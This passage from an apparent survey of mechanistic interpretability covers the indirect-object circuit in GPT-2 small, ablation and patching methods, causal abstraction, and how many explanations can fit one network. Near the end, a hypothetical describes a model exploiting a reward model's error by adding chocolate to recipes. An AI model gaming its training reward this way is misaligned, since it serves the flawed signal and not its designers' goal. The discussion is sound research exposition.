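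| Previous Token and Induction heads | Supply the same signal through the word after the first "John" |
| Backup Name Movers (eight heads) | Copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues checked these roles separately. To test whether the Name Movers copy names in general, they fed name vectors directly through each head's weights. The name appeared among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-Inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and a stronger one for its position.

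If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the account claims, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John. They admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

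### Scoring the circuit

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when every head outside circuit C is set to its mean activation, and let F(M) be the average for the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria.

*Faithfulness* requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. For their 26 heads it was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to react alike to damage. For any set K of heads in the circuit,

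|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. This catches a circuit that omits a duplicate, because removing K ruins the circuit but not the model. The difference was small when the researchers removed random sets or a whole class of heads. When they searched for the worst set, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire preference for the right name.

*Minimality* requires each head v to make a difference in some setting. There should be a set K for which

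|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. Every head changed performance by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which isn't much of a hurdle.

A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came closer to the model on faithfulness, differing from it by only 0.1. It did much worse on completeness, which the researchers tested by removing random sets or whole classes of heads. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness and still leave out parts of the mechanism.

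### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three Name Movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had begun to do the Name Movers' job. Whether the Name Movers are necessary therefore depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Removing them makes little difference if later heads can react, but performance drops sharply if the experimenter cuts only the direct route from one of them to the output.

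Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup comes from dropout, a training technique that switches parts off at random, but they didn't test this. A small drop also doesn't prove that spare heads have taken over. A head that normally counteracts the Name Movers might do so less when their output falls, which would also make the drop smaller. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which examines this "semblance of self-repair", uses a graded test on the circuit. It swaps the activations of 9.6 and 9.9 between paired prompts at strengths from a quarter of a full swap to four times a full swap. Ten of the circuit's other heads come late enough for the swap to affect them, and ten come too early and can serve as a control. Unlike a single ablation, a graded test can distinguish a head that always responds in proportion to the Name Movers from one that switches on only when they fail.

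### How far the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test while varying the details. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Resampling instead of averaging lowered it, as did ablating at every word instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with specific connections at specific words, gave a median score well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the circuit probably leaves out something that weakens this preference in the full model.

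A circuit's score depends even on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave much higher scores, and that some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

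Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, a claim about connections should be tested by changing connections. Others depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation suits one who takes it for granted that the model will output a name.

Other circuits raise similar doubts about size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that two published circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they matched the model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the three criteria to a different task in newer models. A set of 79 heads kept only about 60% of the performance, while a set of 189 did better than the intact model. The study attributes part of the improvement to late heads outside the circuit that,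 on balance, lower performance. Random sets of heads from the same layers performed far worse, so the score depends on which heads are in the circuit and not just on how many.

The indirect-object circuit is a poor test for automated researchers because it is now so well known that an AI agent that "discovers" it may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer that lists the circuit's heads by number and refers to the published work. The answer also contains an error that an experiment would have corrected. It describes head 10.7 as suppressing "John", but that head is one of the Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of the correct name, as *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) also describes.

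### States the network never reaches

An ablated network may do something that the intact one never does. Zero ablation and added noise are most often blamed for this, but replacing an output with its average can be just as unnatural. If a head outputs +1 when Mary comes first and −1 when John does, its mean is 0, a value it never has on a real prompt. A later neuron might respond to 0 in a way that has nothing to do with the task. Resampling avoids this problem for a single head, but resampling many heads from different prompts can still create a combination that no prompt produces.

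Patching a direction within a layer carries a subtler risk. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate it with a network that has three hidden units. For input x, the units have the values

h = (x, 0, x)

and the output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but stays at zero in a normal run. Patching from an input of 5 into a run on 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, adds 2 to each of them, so h becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Neither of these units carries x to the output in a normal run, even though the experiment seems to have found where the network stores x.

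To look for the same effect in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find two directions that carry the position of the repeated name. One was in the MLP layer between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, a layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. The other was in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the patch made the model prefer the wrong name on average.

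| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, the "disconnected part" is the part of the direction that the layer's output weights cancel. In the residual stream, it is the part that the Name Movers don't use to compute where to attend. As in the small network, the effect in the MLP layer depends mostly on the disconnected part, but the residual-stream direction passes every comparison.

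Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that even the third unit, which does carry the input, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. Infinitely many directions have no effect on the output, including mixtures of the second and third units, and the third unit's direction overlaps with some of them. Without that overlap, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this objection, arguing that several parts share the job, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself.

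Wu and colleagues are right that removing the disconnected part can't by itself expose a false direction, but their calculation doesn't affect the result in the last row of the table. Giving the whole MLP layer the exact activations it has on the other prompt made the model slightly more confident in the right name. So the layer as a whole does not ordinarily pass the position on to the Name Movers, whatever we call the direction inside it. Researchers who patch a direction should therefore also patch the whole component that contains it.

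### Editing a fact

Researchers often check where a network stores something by editing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For example, a method called ROME can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It changes the output weights W of one MLP layer to

W + a bᵀ

where the vectors a and b are chosen so that the layer responds to "Eiffel Tower" with a signal for "Rome" and otherwise changes as little as possible. If the edit works, it is tempting to conclude that the layer held the original fact.

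*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objects that a successful edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence of storage is stronger, whether the edit had to be made in that place, or whether that place was the best one to edit. Makelov and colleagues cite it for the finding that ROME succeeds even in layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored.

They also offer an explanation based on GPT-2 XL, a larger model, in which they could closely imitate many ROME edits by changing the activations along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the probability of the new answer rose by less than a thousandth of the possible amount. An edit can thus open a dormant pathway in a layer and add a signal for "Rome" after the model has already retrieved "Paris" elsewhere. This may not matter to someone who only wants to change the answer, but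 it makes the edit poor evidence of where the model retrieves the fact.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check whether a set of parts is enough, but not whether each part does what the researcher says. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a stricter method. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations could be exchanged for others without affecting the behaviour. The experimenter makes all those exchanges at random, along every route through the network, and measures how much performance falls.

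One hypothesis about the bracket network described earlier is that its last layer uses only two facts about a string: whether the depth ever goes negative and whether it ends at zero. To test this on `())(`, the experimenter may replace the "negative" signal with the one from any other string whose depth goes negative, and the final-depth signal with the one from any string that ends at zero, such as `(())`. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still reject the string. If someone claims instead that the network only counts brackets, the experimenter may take every signal from `(())`, and the network will wrongly accept.

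The test can also expose a flaw in the better hypothesis. The "negative" signal is weaker late in a long string, so some exchanges will bring in a very weak one. If the network then accepts the string, the size of the dip matters as well as its presence. Redwood Research used the method on a trained network of this kind and refined its account of how the network checks brackets.

Researchers usually report the result as

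loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − network's loss)

where the baseline is the loss for outputs that have nothing to do with the inputs. If the network's loss is 0.1, the baseline is 0.7 and the scrubbed loss is 0.16, the hypothesis recovers 90%.

A high figure can still mislead. The hypothesis "the output depends on the whole input" allows no exchanges between different inputs, so it recovers 100% even though it explains nothing. *Interpretability Science* points out that errors can cancel in a single average, as when the exchanges make the network too confident on some inputs and not confident enough on others. The test covers only the inputs the experimenter chose, and a rival hypothesis may also pass. The test also multiplies the number of routes, which, according to Miller and colleagues, often makes it impractical for large networks.

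### Which claims an experiment supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its lowest rung covers associations, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Applied to the indirect-object task, their argument gives the following:

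| Result | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A probe recovers the repeated name's position | The information is present | The model uses it |
| Patching head 9.6 changes the answer | Head 9.6 affects the answer on prompts like these | Head 9.6 is the mechanism |
| A circuit keeps 87% of performance | These heads are nearly enough under this ablation | No other set of heads would do |
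| Adding a direction shifts the answer | The direction can control the answer | The model represents the concept by that direction |

They are less convincing when they say that claims about a particular case remain largely unverifiable, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, change one activation and see the result. Nobody can do that with a patient who has already taken a drug. Claims about concepts, such as what the model would have said if it had regarded someone else as the subject, are hard to verify because researchers must first know which activations to change. Claims are also hard to verify when researchers haven't said what to hold fixed, as with the backup heads.

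Joshi and colleagues had language models compare the wording of 185 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. For 53.5% of the claims, readers could take the wording to mean more than the method shows. The figure falls to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" are read only as names. The models agreed with one another only moderately. Joshi and colleagues stress that the finding is about language and doesn't show that the papers' results are unreliable.

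Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions that connect its scores to its causal claims. They propose that authors list those assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. For the indirect-object circuit, one such assumption is that researchers can understand the attention heads without understanding the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left intact in all their tests of the circuit. The model fails at the task if the first MLP layer is removed or if all the later ones are removed together, but not if only one of the later layers is removed.

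## Deciding which algorithm a network runs

An ablation can show that a part of a network matters without showing what the part computes. To support the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm, a researcher has to match the algorithm's intermediate results to the network's activations, then show that changing an intermediate result affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the matched activations affects the network's. How strong this evidence is depends on how freely the researcher can choose the match.

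### Causal abstraction

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, x, y and z. It might compute P = x + y and then add z, or compute Q = y + z and then add x. Both algorithms always give the same total, so we can't tell from ordinary test questions which one the network uses. But they lead to different predictions about what happens if we change the intermediate result.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds a general theory on this idea. It treats the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each variable from earlier ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any program can be written as a causal model. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are x, y, z, P and the total. A *map* between them specifies which activations stand for P and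 how their values correspond to values of P. *Causal abstraction* holds if changes to the algorithm and the matching changes to the network have the same effects.

The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, a kind of patching with a prediction attached:

1. Run the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 7), and save the activations that supposedly hold P.
2. Run it on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but put the saved activations in place of its own.
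3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

Without a swap, the answer for the base input is 6. With one, it depends on what the activations hold:

| What the swapped activations hold | Value from the source | Left over from the base | Predicted output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P = x + y | 9 | z = 3 | 12 |
| Q = y + z | 12 | x = 1 | 13 |
| x alone | 4 | y + z = 5 | 9 |
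| The whole total | 16 | nothing | 16 |

The inputs must be chosen carefully, because some can't separate the two algorithms. If the source were (4, 5, 6), swapping P would give 9 + 3 = 12 and swapping Q would give 11 + 1 = 12.

Researchers repeat the test on many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

IIA = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[ network's output after swap i = algorithm's output after swap i ]

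The bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't, so agreement on 930 of 1,000 pairs gives an IIA of 93%. If the output is only "yes" or "no", guessing can give about 50%. Large networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the practical aim for such networks as *approximate* causal abstraction.

### Looking for a variable spread over several neurons

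Suppose the adding network has a layer of two neurons with the values

u₁ = (x + y) + z

u₂ = (x + y) − z

and its output is u₁. The base input gives (6, 0) and the source gives (16, 2). Swapping the first neuron changes the output to 16, and swapping the second leaves it at 6. Neither result is 12, so neither neuron holds P. But half the sum of the neurons is x + y, and half their difference is z. If we replace the half-sum, 3, with the source's 9 and keep the half-difference at 3, the neurons become (12, 6) and the output is 12. The network does compute P, but stores it in a direction and not in a neuron.

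To find such directions, researchers use an *alignment map* φ, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and then convert back with the inverse, φ⁻¹. *Distributed alignment search* trains φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Researchers usually limit φ to rotations and reflections, in keeping with the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store information in directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit.

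### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the limit. They proved that if φ may be any reversible function, then a φ with perfect IIA exists for every algorithm and every network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
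- In every layer, for each possible answer, some activations would make the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network does the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second condition if activations are exact real numbers. They think the third condition usually holds in practice, though it can fail in language models with a large vocabulary.

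The proof turns φ into something like a lookup table. Suppose an adding network actually computes P, and we want to "show" that it computes Q, using a layer that still keeps x, y and z distinct. We choose a φ that gives every activation vector a new code, such that any single coordinate of the code is enough to identify the vector. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than inputs. In an ordinary run, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and nothing changes. After a swap, some coordinates identify (1, 2, 3) and others identify (4, 5, 7). No ordinary input has this mixed code, so we can choose to have φ⁻¹ map it to activations that make the network output 13, which is Q's answer. Once we do the same for every other pair, the map contains all of Q's answers and the network only has to output them.

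This trick fails on the two-neuron layer because the layer breaks the second condition. Its activations are (6, 0) for both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3). With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the rival predicts 13 for one and 14 for the other, and no φ can produce two answers from the same activations. We can therefore rule out an algorithm when the network discards information that the algorithm needs later.

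A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it would. They used a RevNet, a neural network designed to be reversible, for their flexible maps. The first task was to determine whether two pairs of vectors both match or both don't. A small network with three layers of 16 neurons did this almost perfectly. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which suggests that the network has merged the two checks by then. With RevNet maps, the same algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer indicated where the checks were merged. When the researchers gave the network random weights, the most complex maps still reached an IIA above 80%.

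For one algorithm, which copies the first vector and works out the answer from that, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A RevNet fit 1,000 training pairs with an IIA above 99%, but with 1.28 million pairs its IIA didn't exceed 55% even on the training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the RevNet was probably too small for the complicated function their proof describes.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable, whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, to choose the answer. RevNet maps reached perfect IIA on models of every size before any training, including the two smallest, which never learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave it a nearly perfect IIA at every step.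 The IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance did.

These untrained models don't meet the theorem's last condition. They can't do the task, yet they pass a test meant to show how a model does it. Their success on the test must come largely from the map, which the researchers trained on the algorithm's answers.

### Restricting the map

Allowing only linear maps doesn't settle which algorithm a network runs, though Sutter and colleagues recommend it to anyone with a good reason to think that the relevant features are linear. Several studies report features that networks encode nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to read their own results as support for the linear hypothesis, because linear maps tracked what the model could do, but they admit that they can't justify this formally. Their linear maps also sometimes had a higher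 IIA than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task. Makelov and colleagues showed that a linear direction can also give misleading results by activating a dormant pathway.

Another option is to penalize complex alignment maps. Researchers had the same argument about flexible probes, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks were one response. Other researchers have since used such controls for alignment maps. But nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, which is the problem "The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" describes.

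The most informative check is to test the map on names absent from its training data, because a lookup table built around particular names would fail on new ones. In the main experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the test, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, RevNet maps still worked perfectly and linear maps worked fairly well. This result comes from one task and one model size, and a map that covers every name still exists in theory. But it suggests that training a map is much more likely to produce one that works on new names if the network itself has learned something relevant.

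The map should also count as part of the explanation. A three-line algorithm is a simple account of a network if the map is a rotation, but if the map is an eight-layer network, that network also needs explaining.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

More than one explanation may meet even a fixed and fairly simple standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check a huge number of candidate explanations. They borrow the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Likewise, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standard.

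Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. You can build XOR from simpler logic gates in many ways. One is "A or B, but not both", which combines an OR gate with a NAND gate. Another is "A and not B, or B and not A". They count 56 ways using formulas up to three gates deep.

They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. For each circuit, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that is consistent with the activations. They also started with the two algorithms above and searched the whole network for places where the algorithms' gates pass the interchange test.

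| Candidates | Test | Number that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuits | Computes XOR perfectly without the rest of the network | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits | Every neuron's activations are consistent with its gate | 45,543 |
| Locations for the two chosen algorithms | IIA of 100% | 159 |

The average was 535.8 readings per circuit. Both chosen algorithms had at least one perfect location, so the interchange test didn't distinguish between them.

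The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect locations from 8 to 3,700. The figures for readings are underestimates, because there were too many larger circuits to check. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect location. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though not beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

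Some of this multiplicity comes from lenient tests. A circuit passed if it could perform the task alone, whether or not the intact network relies on it, so many of the 85 would probably fail Wang and colleagues' test of completeness. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network might do the same calculation twice. And XOR has only four inputs, so apart from added noise there are 16 pairs of base and source. For addition, there are endless pairs on which P and Q give different answers, so an algorithm for a richer task has many more chances to fail. The digit experiment doesn't test whether richer tasks rule out more algorithms, because it counted circuits and not algorithms. Still, two different algorithms reached 100%, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats a high IIA as proof.

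### Two analysts, one language model

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can measure how much an explanation depends on the person producing it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same description.

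The analyses differed in seven respects: the search method, the type of ablation, the corrupt inputs, the score, the threshold for including connections, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects them. Every setting came from published software. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit and the rest produced none that met the threshold.

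A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement. It gives the layers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The *flip rate* is the probability that two analyses chosen at random yield different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of analyses and n is the number that yield a given statement. If six of ten analyses said "early" and four said "late", the flip rate would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%.

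| Comparison | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| All settings vary | 73.2% |
| Everyone uses the same type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Everyone uses the same score | 59.4% |
| The statement gives only the layers | 57.3% |
| Only the layers, comparing circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| The same comparison for randomly chosen circuits | 38.2% |

The most common statement, at 41% of the total, placed the behaviour in a distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common, at 28%, placed it in a sparse circuit in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

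The labels "early" and "late" may be compatible, although Mahale regards them as contradictory. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described has early heads that detect the repeated name and late heads that copy the other one. Labeling a circuit only by where most of it lies can make a difference of emphasis look like a disagreement. Different kinds of ablation also test somewhat different claims, so some pairs of analyses addressed different questions. But the circuits weren't just versions of one mechanism. Mahale measured how similarly they function with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.015.

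The last two rows of the table show that the searches' circuits agree more than random ones do, which suggests that the searches find something real, but an auditor needs more than that. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if at least 80% of defensible analyses produce it, or 95% under a stricter standard. No version of the statement reached 80%. The study covers one model and one task, and we don't know whether the results would be the same for a larger model.

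### Several groups of neurons for one answer

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In a demonstration by the company Goodfire, a model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after the researchers removed 18 neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a group needs and whether a different group would have the same effect. Each of his groups has 12 neurons, so he could test all 4,096 subsets of each.

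Yavuz began with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zero-ablating the 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effect carried over to rephrased and new questions. But when he replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, little changed. The activations are nearly the same for every question, so they can't carry the information that the answer is Paris. The comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this.

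The main experiment tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions. To name the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, for example, a model has to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz recorded a group of 12 neurons while the model answered only the first step, then patched their activations into the run on the full question. The model then began its answer with the intermediate step, such as "France", for 26 of the 32 questions. Patching random neurons never had this effect. The groups of neurons also worked on rephrased versions of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions.

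Most of the groups were larger than necessary. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. Often two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it:

| Model | Questions where the full group changed the preference | Of these, questions with two separate sufficient subsets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
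| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Yavuz found separate subsets for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident and 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. He chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so he treats this comparison as exploratory.

Such a pattern is to be expected because the neurons' effects roughly add up, so a subset changes the answer once its total effect exceeds the model's initial preference. Suppose each of 12 neurons reduces the preference by 1. If the preference is 2.5, any three neurons are enough, and there are 220 ways to choose three. If it is 6.5, seven are needed, and any two groups of seven share at least two neurons. On this view, the alternatives are different ways of reaching the same threshold rather than rival mechanisms, and the better explanation is that many neurons each contribute a little. There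 may be only one correct account of how much each neuron contributes, even though there are many correct answers to which neurons changed the answer.

That wouldn't account for everything Yavuz found. Patching in activations from a different two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is disruption unrelated to France or Simba in particular.

### Certifying a circuit

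One way to deal with unstable circuits is to keep only the components that the search still finds when the data changes slightly. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this for any search method. It runs the search many times, each time leaving out a random selection of the example inputs. A component is included in the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and excluded if it is missing from more than that share. Otherwise, the method leaves it undecided.

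This comes with a guarantee, at a chosen level of statistical confidence. No verdict would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

and p is the probability of deleting each example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. With p = 0.5 it is 0, so a useful guarantee requires each run to discard most of the data.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. At best, certified circuits were 56% more accurate than ordinary ones or had 80% fewer components. They also held up better on unusual images. One ordinary circuit for recognising crocodiles included a neuron that responds to birds, presumably because of what else was in the photographs, and certification removed that neuron.

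The guarantee covers only changes to the examples. In Mahale's study, using the same random seed for everyone, and therefore the same sample of prompts, lowered the flip rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while using the same score lowered it by almost 14 points. So two analysts could each certify a circuit and still disagree because they scored the output differently. A search that always returned the same wrong circuit would also pass, so the guarantee doesn't show that a circuit is correct.

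### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks run the same algorithm, whatever it is, instead of choosing between explanations. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other. If both networks run the same algorithm, the two results should be equally likely, and the score, called *congruity*, is close to 1. If a network always resembles its own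 variant more closely, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers that run the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how similar two different programs are.

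On the indirect-object task, average congruity between Pythia and GPT-2 models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies also found different circuits in the two families. If this result holds up, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the findings to one almost 20 times larger. But models in one family also share their training data, which might make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The method also requires a circuit before it can make variants, so it is subject to the instability that Mahale measured. It also relies on linear similarity, the assumption that Sutter and colleagues questioned.

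### What to do when several explanations pass

One response is to insist on a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that people find this satisfying, but preferring simple or sparse explanations still left them with more than one. Rejecting an algorithm because it needs one more neuron than another also seems arbitrary. If a network does the same calculation in two places, insisting on one location would make the explanation worse, because it would leave out the duplication.

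Another response is to treat equivalent explanations as one. This is clearly right for trivial differences, such as whether P is x + y or y + x, and reasonable when two accounts agree about every intervention that anyone could make. Méloux and colleagues compare the second case to classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. This approach doesn't help with P and Q, because they predict different results, 12 and 13, for the same swap.

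A third approach is to choose an explanation based on its intended use. Someone who only wants to change an answer can use any sufficient group of neurons, but removing an ability requires finding all the groups that can produce it, because the ability may survive the loss of one. However, explanations that serve equally well today can lead to different predictions on new inputs, as counting and order-checking did in the bracket networks of Li and colleagues.

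For most purposes, it is best to add constraints that a wrong explanation is likely to fail. Researchers can fix the kind of map, the ablation and the score before they start. They can test the map on new names and on an untrained network, and choose pairs of inputs for which rival algorithms predict different results. Méloux and colleagues would also require a causal reason for leaving out any part of the network. Current tools allow all of this, but a constraint can also exclude the correct explanation, as requiring a linear map would if the network stored the variable nonlinearly. More than one explanation may still meet the constraints, as happened with modular addition, and the researcher then has to look for an intervention that would distinguish them.

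## Explaining why training built the network this way

A researcher who knows which algorithm a network runs may still not know why training produced that algorithm rather than another. The usual answer is that the network's goal requires it. To check this answer, we first have to say which goal we mean.

### Three goals

The *designers' goal* is what the designers wanted the network to do, and the *training objective* is the loss they used to train it. A network may also have a *learned aim*, an outcome that its behaviour keeps bringing about even in situations unlike its training. Many networks, such as a bracket checker that just classifies strings, have nothing worth calling an aim.

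Suppose a company wants a language model to write recipes that people enjoy. It trains the model to get high ratings from a reward model that overrates chocolate, an error that Marks and colleagues described in the documents for their audit. The trained model then puts chocolate in a fish soup, which is a defect to the company even though the training objective rewards it. To find out whether the model learned to aim for high ratings, the company could tell it that the reward model now penalises chocolate. A model with that aim would leave chocolate out, while one that had only picked up a habit would probably keep adding it.

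Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that most methods of making AI systems do what people want work by shaping the training data. The data shapes the network's internal structure, which determines what the network does in new situations. But many settings of the weights can achieve the same loss in qualitatively different ways, as Li and colleagues' bracket networks did. The fact that those networks were trained to check brackets therefore can't explain why some of them only counted.

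### What a part is for, and why it is there

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Most people would say that pumping is its function and thumping isn't, but philosophers disagree about why. Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), defines a function as a contribution to some capacity of a larger system. The heart's function is to pump if we are explaining circulation. If we were explaining how doctors detect heart disease, the thumping would have a function too. This definition doesn't depend on a part's history, so a researcher can apply it to a trained network by choosing a capacity and testing what a part contributes to it.

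In Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973), the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) bases function on a history of copying. We have hearts, for example, because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood and helped them leave descendants. Gradient descent fits Wright's definition better than Millikan's, because it adjusts one set of weights instead of reproducing members of a population. A weight has its value because changes to it lowered the loss. But each change lowered the loss while the rest of the network was still changing, so the reason training built a part may differ from what the part does now.

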